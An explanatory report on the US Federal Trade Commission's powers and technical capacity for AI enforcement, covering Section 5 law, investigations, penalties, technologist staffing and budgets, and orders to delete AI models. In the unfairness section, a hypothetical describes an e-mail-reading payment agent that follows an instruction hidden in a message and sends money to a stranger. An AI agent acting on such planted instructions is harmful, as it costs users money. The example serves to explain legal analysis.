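# The Federal Trade Commission's technical capacity for AI enforcement and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

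## The Federal Trade Commission and its powers over AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States and enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice. Congress created it in 1914 and has expanded its responsibilities since. It now enforces more than 80 statutes, according to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about who controls the agency.

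None of those statutes regulates AI in general. When the FTC pursues an AI company, it usually relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, Congress kept the wording broad because it thought any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date, and it left the agency and the courts to decide what the wording covers. The phrase "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" dates from 1938 but is broad enough to apply to chatbots. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, gives the FTC a much narrower power. The law makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images (sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, published without that person's consent) and requires platforms to remove them on request.

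The hardest cases concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. How well the FTC can handle these cases depends partly on its legal powers and partly on its technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools and access an agency needs to establish technical facts without relying on the company's account. A lawyer can check a false price against a receipt, but checking a claim about how often a model gives dangerous answers requires running the model, reading its logs or examining the company's own tests. The FTC has hired people who can do this, since 2023 through its Office of Technology, but the law determines which facts they have to establish.

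### Who leads the agency

Five commissioners lead the FTC. The President nominates them and picks the chair, and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the causes the statute required for removal. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will.

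*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) called this "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". The FTC lists two sitting commissioners, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. A third Republican, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, had a Senate hearing on December 1, 2026, according to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). The *Federal Trade Commission Act* lets the remaining commissioners use all the agency's powers when seats are empty. In the summer of 2026, the two commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about AI. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) pointed out that the proposal came out within days of the court's ruling and closely tracks the administration's AI agenda.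 Predicting what the FTC will do about AI now requires following the White House as well as the case law.

### Deception

The FTC still applies the test for deception that it set out in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). The agency must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The agency does not have to prove that the practice fooled anyone.

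If the maker of an AI bookkeeper for small shops advertised that it sorts expenses correctly 99 percent of the time, but the maker's own tests showed 81 percent, the FTC would have a nearly textbook deception case. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and accuracy is essential to a bookkeeping product. A warning in the terms of service that AI can make mistakes would probably not protect the maker, since the FTC has long held that fine print may fail to correct a misleading headline. If the maker had only called its product "the bookkeeper of your dreams", the FTC would most likely have allowed it as puffery, an exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. But the agency once rejected that defense from a seller who had described a television antenna as an "electronic miracle".

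The bookkeeper's mistakes would not be deceptive in themselves. Under the proposed AI statement, as the law firm Spencer Fane summarizes it, wrong answers that result from real technical limits do not violate Section 5 on their own, though overstating how rarely a system errs still could. The case therefore depends on the difference between the advertised number and the measured one. Here the maker had already measured it, so the FTC would only need to obtain the file. If the maker had never tested the product, or had tested it badly, the agency would need someone who could test it.

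The FTC also proposes that a company may be acting deceptively if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. This would be much harder to prove than a false accuracy figure. The evidence would be in training data and internal instructions, and investigators would have to separate deliberate distortion from the ordinary choices involved in training any model.

### Unfairness

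A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, the agency must show that the practice seriously harms consumers or is likely to, that they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads a customer's e-mail and pays the bills it finds there. The company promises nothing about security. A stranger can hide an instruction in a message, and the agent will follow it and send the stranger money. The injury is financial, as is usual in unfairness cases. Customers cannot see the hidden text or inspect the agent, and the FTC said in 1980 that hiring an expert to test a product may be too expensive to be practicable. Asking the customer to confirm each new payee would be a small burden, so leaving out that step has few benefits to weigh against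 the losses. If the only available fix made the agent useless, the third part of the unfairness test would be much harder to satisfy, because the FTC also considers the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

Much of the argument over frontier models is about whether there is an injury at all. The 1980 statement rules out "trivial or merely speculative harms", but a footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people, or if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". An agent that has already broken into somebody's computers meets this test fairly easily. A model that might one day help someone build a weapon is a harder case, even though the outcome would be much worse, unless the FTC can produce evidence of how large the risk is.

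The other dispute is over who causes the injury when a customer misuses a general tool. In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson, not yet chair, dissented, arguing that the agency was stretching its authority by penalizing a developer for what third parties might do. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the agency had vacated the order. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan compares this history with Ferguson's more recent remarks on autonomous agents, which treated an agent as a tool and its company as responsible for its actions. The two positions are compatible, since a person chose to write the fake reviews, while a runaway agent may do something that nobody outside the company chose. Still, the FTC's view of how far unfairness reaches has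 shifted considerably in two years without any change in the statute.

### From a complaint to an order

A case often begins with complaints from the public, which the FTC collects in a database called Consumer Sentinel and shares with other federal, state and local enforcers. An employee's tip or a news report can also start one. If the matter looks serious, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a subpoena. Both instruments can compel existing documents and testimony, but a civil investigative demand can also require written reports and answers to questions (FTC, 2025). This matters for AI because investigators can make a developer explain in writing how it tested a safeguard, even if no document on the subject exists.

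The recipient may ask the full commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the recipient faces contempt penalties only if it defies the court's order. Lawyers on both sides usually negotiate scope and deadlines. An agency with few technical staff is at some disadvantage in these negotiations, because it has to know which logs or test results exist before it can ask for them by name.

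The commission ordinarily keeps its investigations nonpublic, but it can disclose one when it decides that disclosure is in the public interest. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. Many companies settle at this point through a consent order, in which they accept binding terms without admitting liability and give up their right to challenge the terms in court. The FTC takes public comment, normally for 30 days, before making the order final. Such orders commonly last 20 years and may forbid a type of claim or require the company to run a security program, keep records or report on its compliance. The FTC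 monitors all its orders. In an AI case, this can mean checking for years whether a changing product still meets terms that lawyers wrote for an earlier version.

A company that contests the FTC's charges may face a trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. It can appeal the decision to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The FTC can instead sue in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct.

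### Studies under Section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct and practices, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. The FTC uses this power to study whole industries. Recipients have much the same right to object as they do with a civil investigative demand. A company that still ignores a 6(b) order 30 days after a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day.

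The FTC uses a civil investigative demand to investigate possible violations, whereas a 6(b) order need not lead to a lawsuit and often ends in a published report. In January 2025, FTC staff published one such report on the partnerships between large technology companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and the developers of frontier models. A 6(b) order is better suited to an agency that is still learning how an industry works, because the agency can put the same questions to several competitors and compare their answers. However, the order does not prohibit any conduct, and the companies write the answers themselves.

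### When the FTC can take money

A company does not usually have to pay a civil penalty, a fine that goes to the government, for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021, the FTC lost its best way to get refunds for consumers. For decades it had gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) and asked for refunds along with an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a lower court had ordered a payday lending business to pay about $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not such payments.

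Other routes to money remain, on the conditions that the FTC describes:

| What the company did | What the FTC can seek | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Violated Section 5 for the first time | An order to stop; refunds only through a second lawsuit, after an administrative order has survived all appeals | For refunds, that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
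| Breached a final FTC order | A civil penalty for each violation, and further court orders | The breach |
| Broke an FTC trade regulation rule | A civil penalty for each violation, and refunds | For penalties, that the company knew or should have known of the rule's prohibition; for refunds, the breach and the injury |
| Broke a statute that Congress tied to the penalties for rules, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The same as for a rule | The same as for a rule |
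| Copied a practice that the FTC had condemned in a litigated administrative case against someone else | A civil penalty | Actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful |

Some companies still agree to pay in a settlement, but the FTC bargains from a weaker position than it did before 2021. For a large AI developer, the immediate consequences of a first violation may be little more than legal fees and a promise made in a consent order. That order is important to the FTC because the next offense would breach it. Much of the technical burden therefore falls in the years after the settlement, when someone has to notice the breach.

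### Limits that matter for AI

The FTC cannot license AI developers, and no company needs its approval before releasing a model. In the FTC's antitrust work, by contrast, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, and they may not close the deal until they have supplied the information it requests. The FTC may seek an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, so it could in principle act before a model's release, but it would first have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge. It could also write a rule for AI products, but it must have reason to believe that a harmful practice is already prevalent, and it must offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. This procedure is slow for a field in which products change every few months.

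Developers' promises widen the FTC's reach somewhat. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in the autumn of 2026. This is plausible under the deception test, at least for commitments that would matter to consumers, and the FTC already treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. However, a developer can avoid this kind of liability by promising less.

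The FTC has also been willing to leave technical questions to others. In its 1980 statement, it said it had denied a petition for fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants because bodies with more suitable expertise were studying the safety of fluorocarbons. Commissioners who did not want to judge the safety of frontier models could use the same reasoning.

Finally, banks and common carriers fall largely outside Section 5. So do most nonprofits, because the FTC Act covers corporations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members. The nonprofit exemption offers little protection to the big developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses through for-profit companies, but it matters more for the groups that test their models. The FTC generally cannot sue a true nonprofit under Section 5, but it can still demand evidence from one, because it can send a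 civil investigative demand to any legal entity that holds relevant documents or information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is part of the 2026 investigation.

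## How the FTC hired technologists, 2010 to 2026

The FTC can make little use of evidence from a group such as METR unless someone on its staff can interpret it. The agency calls the people who do this technologists, and they may be software engineers, data scientists or security researchers. The FTC has hired them mostly since 2010, and never in large numbers.

The FTC employed scientists long before it employed programmers. In 1940 it set up a medical division to assess advertisers' claims about foods, drugs and cosmetics. By 1953 a successor, the Division of Scientific Opinions, was testing samples of products under investigation, according to *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), a report by the FTC's technologists. In 1999 the agency opened an Internet Lab, where investigators could search for online fraud on secure computers and preserve web pages as evidence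 for court. The lab supplied equipment and software, but lawyers still needed someone who could explain how a product worked.

### The first technologists

In 2010 the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which handles unfair and deceptive practices, created a Mobile Tech Unit to help it understand the problems that smartphones and apps were causing consumers. The FTC created the post of chief technologist in 2011, and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was the first to hold it. Chief technologists advised on policy and individual cases, but they had no central office of technologists to run until 2023.

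In 2015 the mobile unit became the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which covered all technology. Its staff helped with investigations and did their own research on how soon criminals misuse data after a breach, whether Facebook delivered ads in a discriminatory way, and what smart TV makers collect about their customers' viewing.

The FTC had trouble keeping its technical leaders. Eight people had held the chief technologist's post by March 2024, an average of less than two years each. Erie Meyer arrived in June 2021 and left that autumn to become chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), as MeriTalk reported. The FTC then had "just nine technologists" among about 1,120 full-time-equivalent employees, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had worked in the FTC's technology research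 office, told Digiday that the agency had struggled for years to hire many technologists.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, also looked for expertise outside the civil service. In November 2021 she brought in Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI (Executive Gov, 2021). Their job was to advise the chair, so their arrival did little to relieve a shortage of technical staff on individual cases.

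### The Office of Technology

In February 2023 the commissioners voted 4–0 to create the Office of Technology, headed by Meyer's successor, Stephanie Nguyen. Nguyen had worked on the design of digital services at the White House. The FTC said the office would support investigations and lawsuits, advise on studies and policy, and follow new technology in the market.

Nguyen planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double the number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That implies a target of about two dozen, or 2 percent of the agency's staff. She wanted security engineers, data scientists, AI experts and researchers who study how people use computers. One of their jobs would be to examine claims about an AI product and decide "whether it's snake oil".

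The FTC wrote in January 2025 that the new staff worked directly with lawyers in both its consumer protection and competition bureaus. In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, the agency proposed hiring more software engineers, designers and researchers, according to a profile of the office by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology (Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology*).

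No current count of the FTC's technologists is public. The last known figures are from 2021, when the agency had nine, and February 2023, when it planned to hire about 12 more. It is unclear how many of those 12 it hired and how many remain.

The number of technologists at the FTC also depends on whether one counts the Division of Litigation Technology and Analysis, for which the agency budgeted 38 full-time positions in fiscal 2025. That is more positions than were ever planned for the Office of Technology. The division does much of the work of building document-review software and handling very large data sets, which the Office of Technology does not usually do. But its staff mainly run the tools that investigators and trial lawyers use, and an agency could have many such specialists and still have nobody who could judge whether a developer had tested its model properly.

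### What a technologist does in a case

Suppose the FTC suspects a company of misleading users about its emotional support chatbot. The company promises that conversations never reach advertisers and claims that the chatbot recognizes 90 percent of messages from people in crisis.

A technologist can start before the company knows about the investigation. She installs the app on a test phone and routes its connection through a proxy, a program that records what passes between the phone and the internet. Most apps encrypt their traffic, so she has to make the phone trust the proxy's security certificate, and some apps detect this and won't connect. If the recording works, it may show the phone sending an advertising company a device number and the name of the screen the user has opened, such as "panic attacks". This would be strong evidence that the company broke the first promise.

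The recording cannot show what the company's servers pass on later. The FTC needs a civil investigative demand to find that out, and the usefulness of the response depends heavily on how precise the demand is. A request for all documents about data sharing might produce thousands of e-mails and no answer. A technologist would ask for the structure of the database, the server logs for particular weeks and a list of every outside service that receives data. On the crisis claim, she would ask which version of the model the company tested, on which messages, and who decided what counted as a crisis. The FTC's 2024 report gives similar sample questions for investigating a digital platform, such as at what point the platform makes data anonymous and where it stores its encryption keys.

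When a company's files arrive, the technologist checks whether they are complete and match the company's written answers. Logs may have gaps, and the code may show that a privacy setting marked "off" still lets some data through. She has to document the analysis well enough for someone else to repeat it, because the company's experts will look for errors.

Next she tests the chatbot by sending it messages from people in crisis. If it recognizes 16 of 20, or 80 percent, she has not proved much, because a chatbot that recognizes 90 percent of such messages would do that badly about 13 percent of the time by chance. If it recognizes 160 of 200, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because a 90 percent chatbot would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tests. The company could still object that her messages do not resemble those of real users, and in court this would probably matter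 more than the statistics. She also has to show that she tested the version consumers were using when the company made its claim. Developers replace models often, and the old version may exist only on the company's servers.

If the company settles, the technologist helps write the order. A term requiring "reasonable safeguards" would leave both sides arguing for years about what is reasonable. She might instead propose that the company run an agreed test on each new version of the chatbot before release, keep the results and logs, and report any score below a set level. The FTC could check compliance fairly easily, but the terms could go out of date as the chatbot changes.

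### The 2024 report on technical capacity

The Office of Technology's staff wrote *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* after their first year, as a guide for other agencies. They drew on colleagues across the FTC, the agency's old annual reports, and job descriptions from several federal bodies. They did not survey technologists or compare cases with and without technical help. The report is therefore good evidence of how the office worked, but not of whether technical help improved the outcomes of its cases.

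The report lists eleven other countries whose competition or consumer agencies had increased their technical capacity, along with the European Commission. In the United States, it mentions the CFPB's team of technologists, several state offices and the Justice Department, which appointed its first chief science and technology advisor in February 2024. The comparison includes no headcounts or budgets, so readers cannot tell whether the FTC was ahead of these agencies or behind them.

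The paper is more useful on how to organize such a staff. An agency can keep its technologists in one central office, as the FTC does, and lend them to whichever team needs them. It can also place them permanently within teams of lawyers, where they come to know one subject well, or spread them across regional offices. The central model probably suits an agency with so few technologists. If the FTC's only expert in advertising technology belonged to a single division, she might have little to do whenever that division had no advertising case. The disadvantage is that lawyers have to realize they need technical help and ask for it, and they may not do so until they have already sent a badly worded demand.

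The report tells agencies to think about leadership, resources and culture, but it does not list the FTC's own obstacles to hiring, one of which is pay. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC explained that the law does not let it use the same pay scale as the CFPB or the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it blamed pay for its middling score in a staff satisfaction survey. An engineer who wants to work in government can therefore often earn more at another regulator, and could earn more still at an AI company. Slow hiring seems to be a smaller problem. In fiscal 2024 the FTC took an average of 48 days from the closing of a vacancy to a tentative offer, down from 65 two years earlier.

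The FTC also told Congress that its computers could not store and analyze all the data its cases required, and that this data was growing by 15 percent a year. It asked for $3.2 million to expand its big-data capabilities, largely by moving to cloud storage. It reported that its headquarters network had not had a major upgrade in almost ten years. An agency that struggles to store its evidence will have trouble analyzing it, even though reading a company's logs does not require the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

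### In-house experts or outside ones

When the FTC opened the Office of Technology, it argued that it could not "rely solely" on hiring a professor or consultant for each case. Nguyen's reason was that technology was changing too fast and appearing in too many industries. Tejas Narechania, who directs a law and technology center at Berkeley, told Popular Science that in-house experts would also let the agency use its own knowledge instead of depending on the companies it is supposed to scrutinize.

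The best argument for permanent staff may be timing. Lawyers usually know they need an outside expert once they have a technical dispute, but by then they have chosen what to demand and may not have requested the logs that would settle it. A staff technologist can examine a product before there is a case and apply what she learned in one investigation to the next. She may still be there several years later when the company submits a report under its order, by which time an outside expert's contract will usually have ended.

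Cost is a weak objection to hiring a dozen technologists. The FTC's 2026 budget request includes about $234,000 per employee for pay and benefits. At that average, the dozen would cost $2.8 million a year, less than 1 percent of the agency's budget.

Outside experts also have advantages. No group of two dozen people can cover everything from advertising auctions to the training of frontier models, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A judge may also give more weight to an independent professor than to an FTC employee. The agency accepts this to some extent, since the job description in its 2024 report says that technologists may help find external expert witnesses. But many of the people who know frontier models best have a conflict of interest, because they work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to.

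The FTC needs both permanent technologists and outside experts. A small permanent staff can write the demands, choose the outside experts and notice when those experts are wrong, while the outsiders can supply deeper expertise and testify. According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the agency committed $73 million to "advisory and assistance services" in fiscal 2025. This accounting category is broad, so the figure does not show how much went to technical experts. If the FTC lost most of its own technologists, it could still buy advice but would be less able to judge its quality.

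### Departures and new leaders since January 2025

The Office of Technology has continued under the new administration, but its leadership has been unstable. Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had graduated from university in 2021, succeeded Nguyen in February 2025, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). His background differed from that of computer scientists like Felten, although technology policy had always been one of the office's fields. By December 5, 2025, the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) listed Ian Mason as the office's acting head, making him the fourth person to lead the FTC's technologists since June 2021.

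The FTC also dismissed at least a dozen probationary employees across the agency in early 2025, according to The Verge's *The FTC is being hit by terminations*. Probationary employees are usually new to the government or to their role, so a unit that has recently been hiring is especially vulnerable to such cuts. It is unknown whether any of those dismissed were technologists.

Around the start of April 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, moved into FTC offices. According to Axios' *DOGE staffers move into FTC office* (2025), an agency spokesman said they would begin with wasteful contracts and grants and were not looking at personnel "yet". The focus on contracts matters because the FTC uses them to obtain outside experts. The two fired commissioners, Slaughter and Bedoya, were more worried about access to information.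 In their *Joint statement of Commissioners Rebecca Kelly Slaughter & Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025), they warned that the FTC holds confidential business data that "can move markets" and that DOGE must not see it. They had no evidence that DOGE had done so. Still, a developer that doubted the FTC could keep its data confidential would have reason to resist a demand for model weights or internal test results.

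Hughes (2025) reported in *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* that the division, which handles many of the agency's technology cases, lost four of its 48 full-time employees between mid-January and August 2025, a smaller share than the agency average. *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations*, a review by the law firm Steptoe, reports that about one in five federal lawyers left between the end of 2024 and March 2026, and puts the decline at the FTC at around 60 lawyers. Technologists cannot bring cases without lawyers, so these departures limit what the technical staff can do even if no technologists leave.

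In July 2026 the FTC also lost its chief information officer, Mark Gray, and did not immediately announce a replacement (Bennet, 2026, *Mark Gray Resigns as FTC CIO*). Gray ran the FTC's computer systems and, as chief artificial intelligence officer, oversaw the agency's own use of AI, a role less relevant to AI enforcement than the title suggests. His departure matters mainly because the agency was trying to modernize the systems that hold its evidence.

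### Budgets and staff numbers

The FTC had 1,719 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal year 1980 and only 1,119 in fiscal year 2022. Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent, and each fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. The FTC's published tables show that its staff grew quickly under Khan and had begun to shrink again by 2025.

| Fiscal year | Annual funding | Staff (full-time equivalents) | What is known about technologists |
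|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $292 million | 1,136 | Mobile Tech Unit created |
| 2021 | $351 million | 1,123 | Nine, as reported in 2021 |
| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 | About 12 hires planned |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 | No published count |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 | No published count |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 requested | No published count; 19 new positions of all kinds requested for the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
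| 2027 | $426.7 million requested | 1,183 requested | No published count |

The fall from 1,292 to 1,225 probably understates the cuts, because the 2025 figure is an average over a year that began before the cuts started. In its fiscal 2026 request, the FTC proposed cutting its staff to 1,100, which was 15 percent below its headcount on the day President Trump took office. It told Congress it was starting to plan for "a reduced workforce". Congress gave it the $383.6 million it had asked for, about 10 percent less than the year before.

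That request did include $10 million to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with $4 million for 19 positions and $6 million for systems to store graphic and sensitive evidence securely. The agency explained that this work was unlike its other enforcement. It did not say how many of the 19 would be technologists, and many may be investigators or lawyers. In April 2026, a month before enforcement was due to begin, the FTC was still "actively seeking" people with the right background and skills, according to its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee.

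The FTC has asked for $426.7 million for fiscal 2027, which would roughly restore its 2025 budget. Ferguson justified the increase by citing the cost of lawsuits and the need to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, MLex (2026) reported in June. He may well want more technologists too, but MLex did not report that as a reason. Both years' requests divide planned spending by activity and do not list the Office of Technology separately, so Congress cannot tell from these tables whether the office is growing or shrinking.

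AI specialists are even harder to count. The FTC lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the office's areas of expertise on a web page that also invites job applications. It does not state there how many staff work on AI or whether any of them has trained or tested a frontier model. Training or testing such a model takes different skills from analyzing an app's traffic, and someone who can do it can earn far more at an AI developer.

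The FTC used to require some former employees to get its permission before they worked on certain matters, a rule stricter than those of most other agencies. It abolished the requirement in September 2026 in an amendment to its *Rules of Practice* (2026), explaining that the rule had "chilled" its recruitment of economists and technologists. The change should help it hire technologists, because few engineers want a modest government salary if taking the job also complicates getting their next one. It also removes a check on technologists who leave for the companies they have been investigating. Government-wide conflict-of-interest laws still apply to them, but the FTC will no longer review their plans in advance.

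## Orders to delete data and models, from 2019

The FTC began ordering companies to destroy AI models in 2019, more than three years before it opened its Office of Technology. It did so because a company that deleted unlawfully obtained data could still have what it most wanted, a model trained on that data. Lawyers call these orders "algorithmic disgorgement". The term comes from court orders to hand over wrongful profits, but here the company deletes the model instead of handing it over.

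Seven cases brought between 2019 and 2023 show what the FTC asked for:

| Company | Wrong alleged | What had to go | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceived Facebook users about the data an app collected | The data and anything derived from it, including algorithms | None | 10 days after the order took effect |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled photo app users about face recognition; kept the photos of people who had left | Photos, face data and models | None | 30 days for photos, 90 for face data and models |
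| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's health data without parental consent | Data and models | $1.5 million penalty | 30 days for data, 90 for models |
| Amazon, over Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings; failed to honor some deletion requests | Recordings, location data and inactive child profiles, but no existing models | $25 million penalty | Six months to start identifying inactive profiles, then 90 days to delete the data in each |
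| Ring (2023) | Let staff watch customers' videos; trained algorithms on videos without consent; had weak security | Videos that staff had reviewed, face data and traceable models | More than $5.6 million in refunds | 30 days for videos, 90 for the rest |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Data and models | $6 million penalty, suspended | 60 days for data, 90 for models |
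| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition in its stores without reasonable safeguards | Images and models, including those held by third parties | None | 45 days for images, 60 to instruct third parties |

All three civil penalties came from cases under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data online from children under 13. Unlike Section 5, COPPA allows penalties for a first violation. For a company like Everalbum, which paid nothing, losing the models was the main punishment.

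### The first order

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that used an app to harvest Facebook data. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to destroy the data and any work product that came from it "in whole or in part", including "any algorithms or equations". The firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, had already accepted similar terms, as the FTC noted in its opinion on the case.

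The order probably destroyed little of value. The firm had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute. The 10-day deadline for any data held by British regulators also didn't start until the data was returned. The order's lasting contribution was its wording, which the FTC could reuse against a company still in business.

### Everalbum, step by step

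Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people installed, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. Users uploaded pictures from their phones or from services such as Facebook and Dropbox. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them. It turned on face recognition for everyone and gave users no way to turn it off. Users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union got a choice in May 2018, but everyone else did not get one until April 2019. In the meantime, Everalbum implied in a help article that face recognition ran only for people who had enabled it. When the company asked users whether they wanted face recognition, about a quarter of the roughly 300,000 who answered said no.

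The company was also using the photos to build a product. Friends first used publicly available face recognition technology, but Everalbum wanted its own. A face recognition model learns to turn a picture of a face into a string of numbers, called a face embedding, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers. To learn this, it needs several pictures of each person, labeled as such. Ever's users had supplied those labels by tagging their friends and relatives.

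Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum ran scripts that extracted faces from users' photos. The scripts rejected blurry, small and duplicate images and kept people who appeared often enough under the same tag. The company combined millions of these faces with public datasets to make four training sets. It tested and discarded the technology it built from the first two. It sent the results of the third to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that compares the accuracy of face recognition systems. It used the technology from the fourth in the Ever app and in services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

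Everalbum built the fourth set only with photos from people who had turned face recognition on, but the FTC still made it destroy the resulting model. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of the mobile app, with no exception for those who had consented. This was probably because the consent was too narrow. The pop-up asked users whether they wanted albums of themselves and their friends, and didn't mention a product for businesses. The company could, however, keep the face embeddings of users who expressly agreed to them before the deadline.

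The phrase "in whole or in part" also meant that the FTC did not have to measure how much Ever's photos had improved each model, because a model was covered if any of the photos had been used to develop it.

The order took effect in May 2021. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the face embeddings and models. It had to confirm each deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. A year later, it had to submit a longer sworn report on its compliance. The FTC could demand more reports or records at ten days' notice, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. The order did not require an outside auditor to confirm that the models had been deleted.

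The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed its report in May 2022. Only one sentence covered the deletions, and it confirmed that the company had submitted its statements on time. Paravision also said that the technology it was selling had not been trained on Ever data. It said its training images came from public datasets, consenting employees, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. An FTC technologist could test this claim by asking for the list of training images behind each model on sale and the records of each training run. It is unknown whether anyone at the FTC did so.

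Paravision also reported that its technology ranked among the best in the world in NIST's tests. The company seems to have replaced its models within about a year, presumably because it had kept its engineers and code and could obtain other images. If its account is accurate, the remedy worked about as well as anyone could hope, because the company lost what it had gained from the photos but stayed in business.

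Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up algorithms built on the data. Both companies could afford these payments, so he had reason to think that losing a model would worry them more.

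### How the later orders changed the terms

In the Kurbo case, the FTC reused the definition from the Everalbum order almost word for word. According to the Justice Department's settlement announcement, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had marketed Kurbo's weight management service for children as young as eight. A commentary on JD Supra noted that nothing showed which algorithms the order covered, if any. If a company never had any affected models, its sworn statement that it destroyed them all means little.

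Edmodo, an education platform, received similar terms in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023). It also had to report how many accounts had proper consent, which gave the FTC some figures to check. The court suspended the $6 million penalty based on the company's sworn financial statements, so Edmodo would owe the money only if those statements were false or incomplete.

The FTC treated Amazon more leniently. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) barred Amazon from using the deleted Alexa recordings to create or improve models, but expressly allowed it to use models it had created before the deletion. The order therefore did not require algorithmic disgorgement, although the FTC had accused Amazon of deleting files from some databases while keeping them in others for its own use.

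Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of home security cameras, did have to delete models. But the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covered only models that Ring had identified, or reasonably could identify, as built from the reviewed videos. A company with poor records might honestly fail to find some of them. Ring could also keep a model if its chief executive explained in a sworn statement why deletion was "technically infeasible". Someone at the FTC would then have to judge whether the explanation made sense. The order did require independent assessments, but these were of Ring's privacy and security program.

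These were the only two of the seven orders that explicitly protected some models from deletion, and both involved Amazon businesses. A company with valuable models and good lawyers could plausibly bargain harder over such clauses than a small app developer, but two cases are too few to establish that large companies get better terms.

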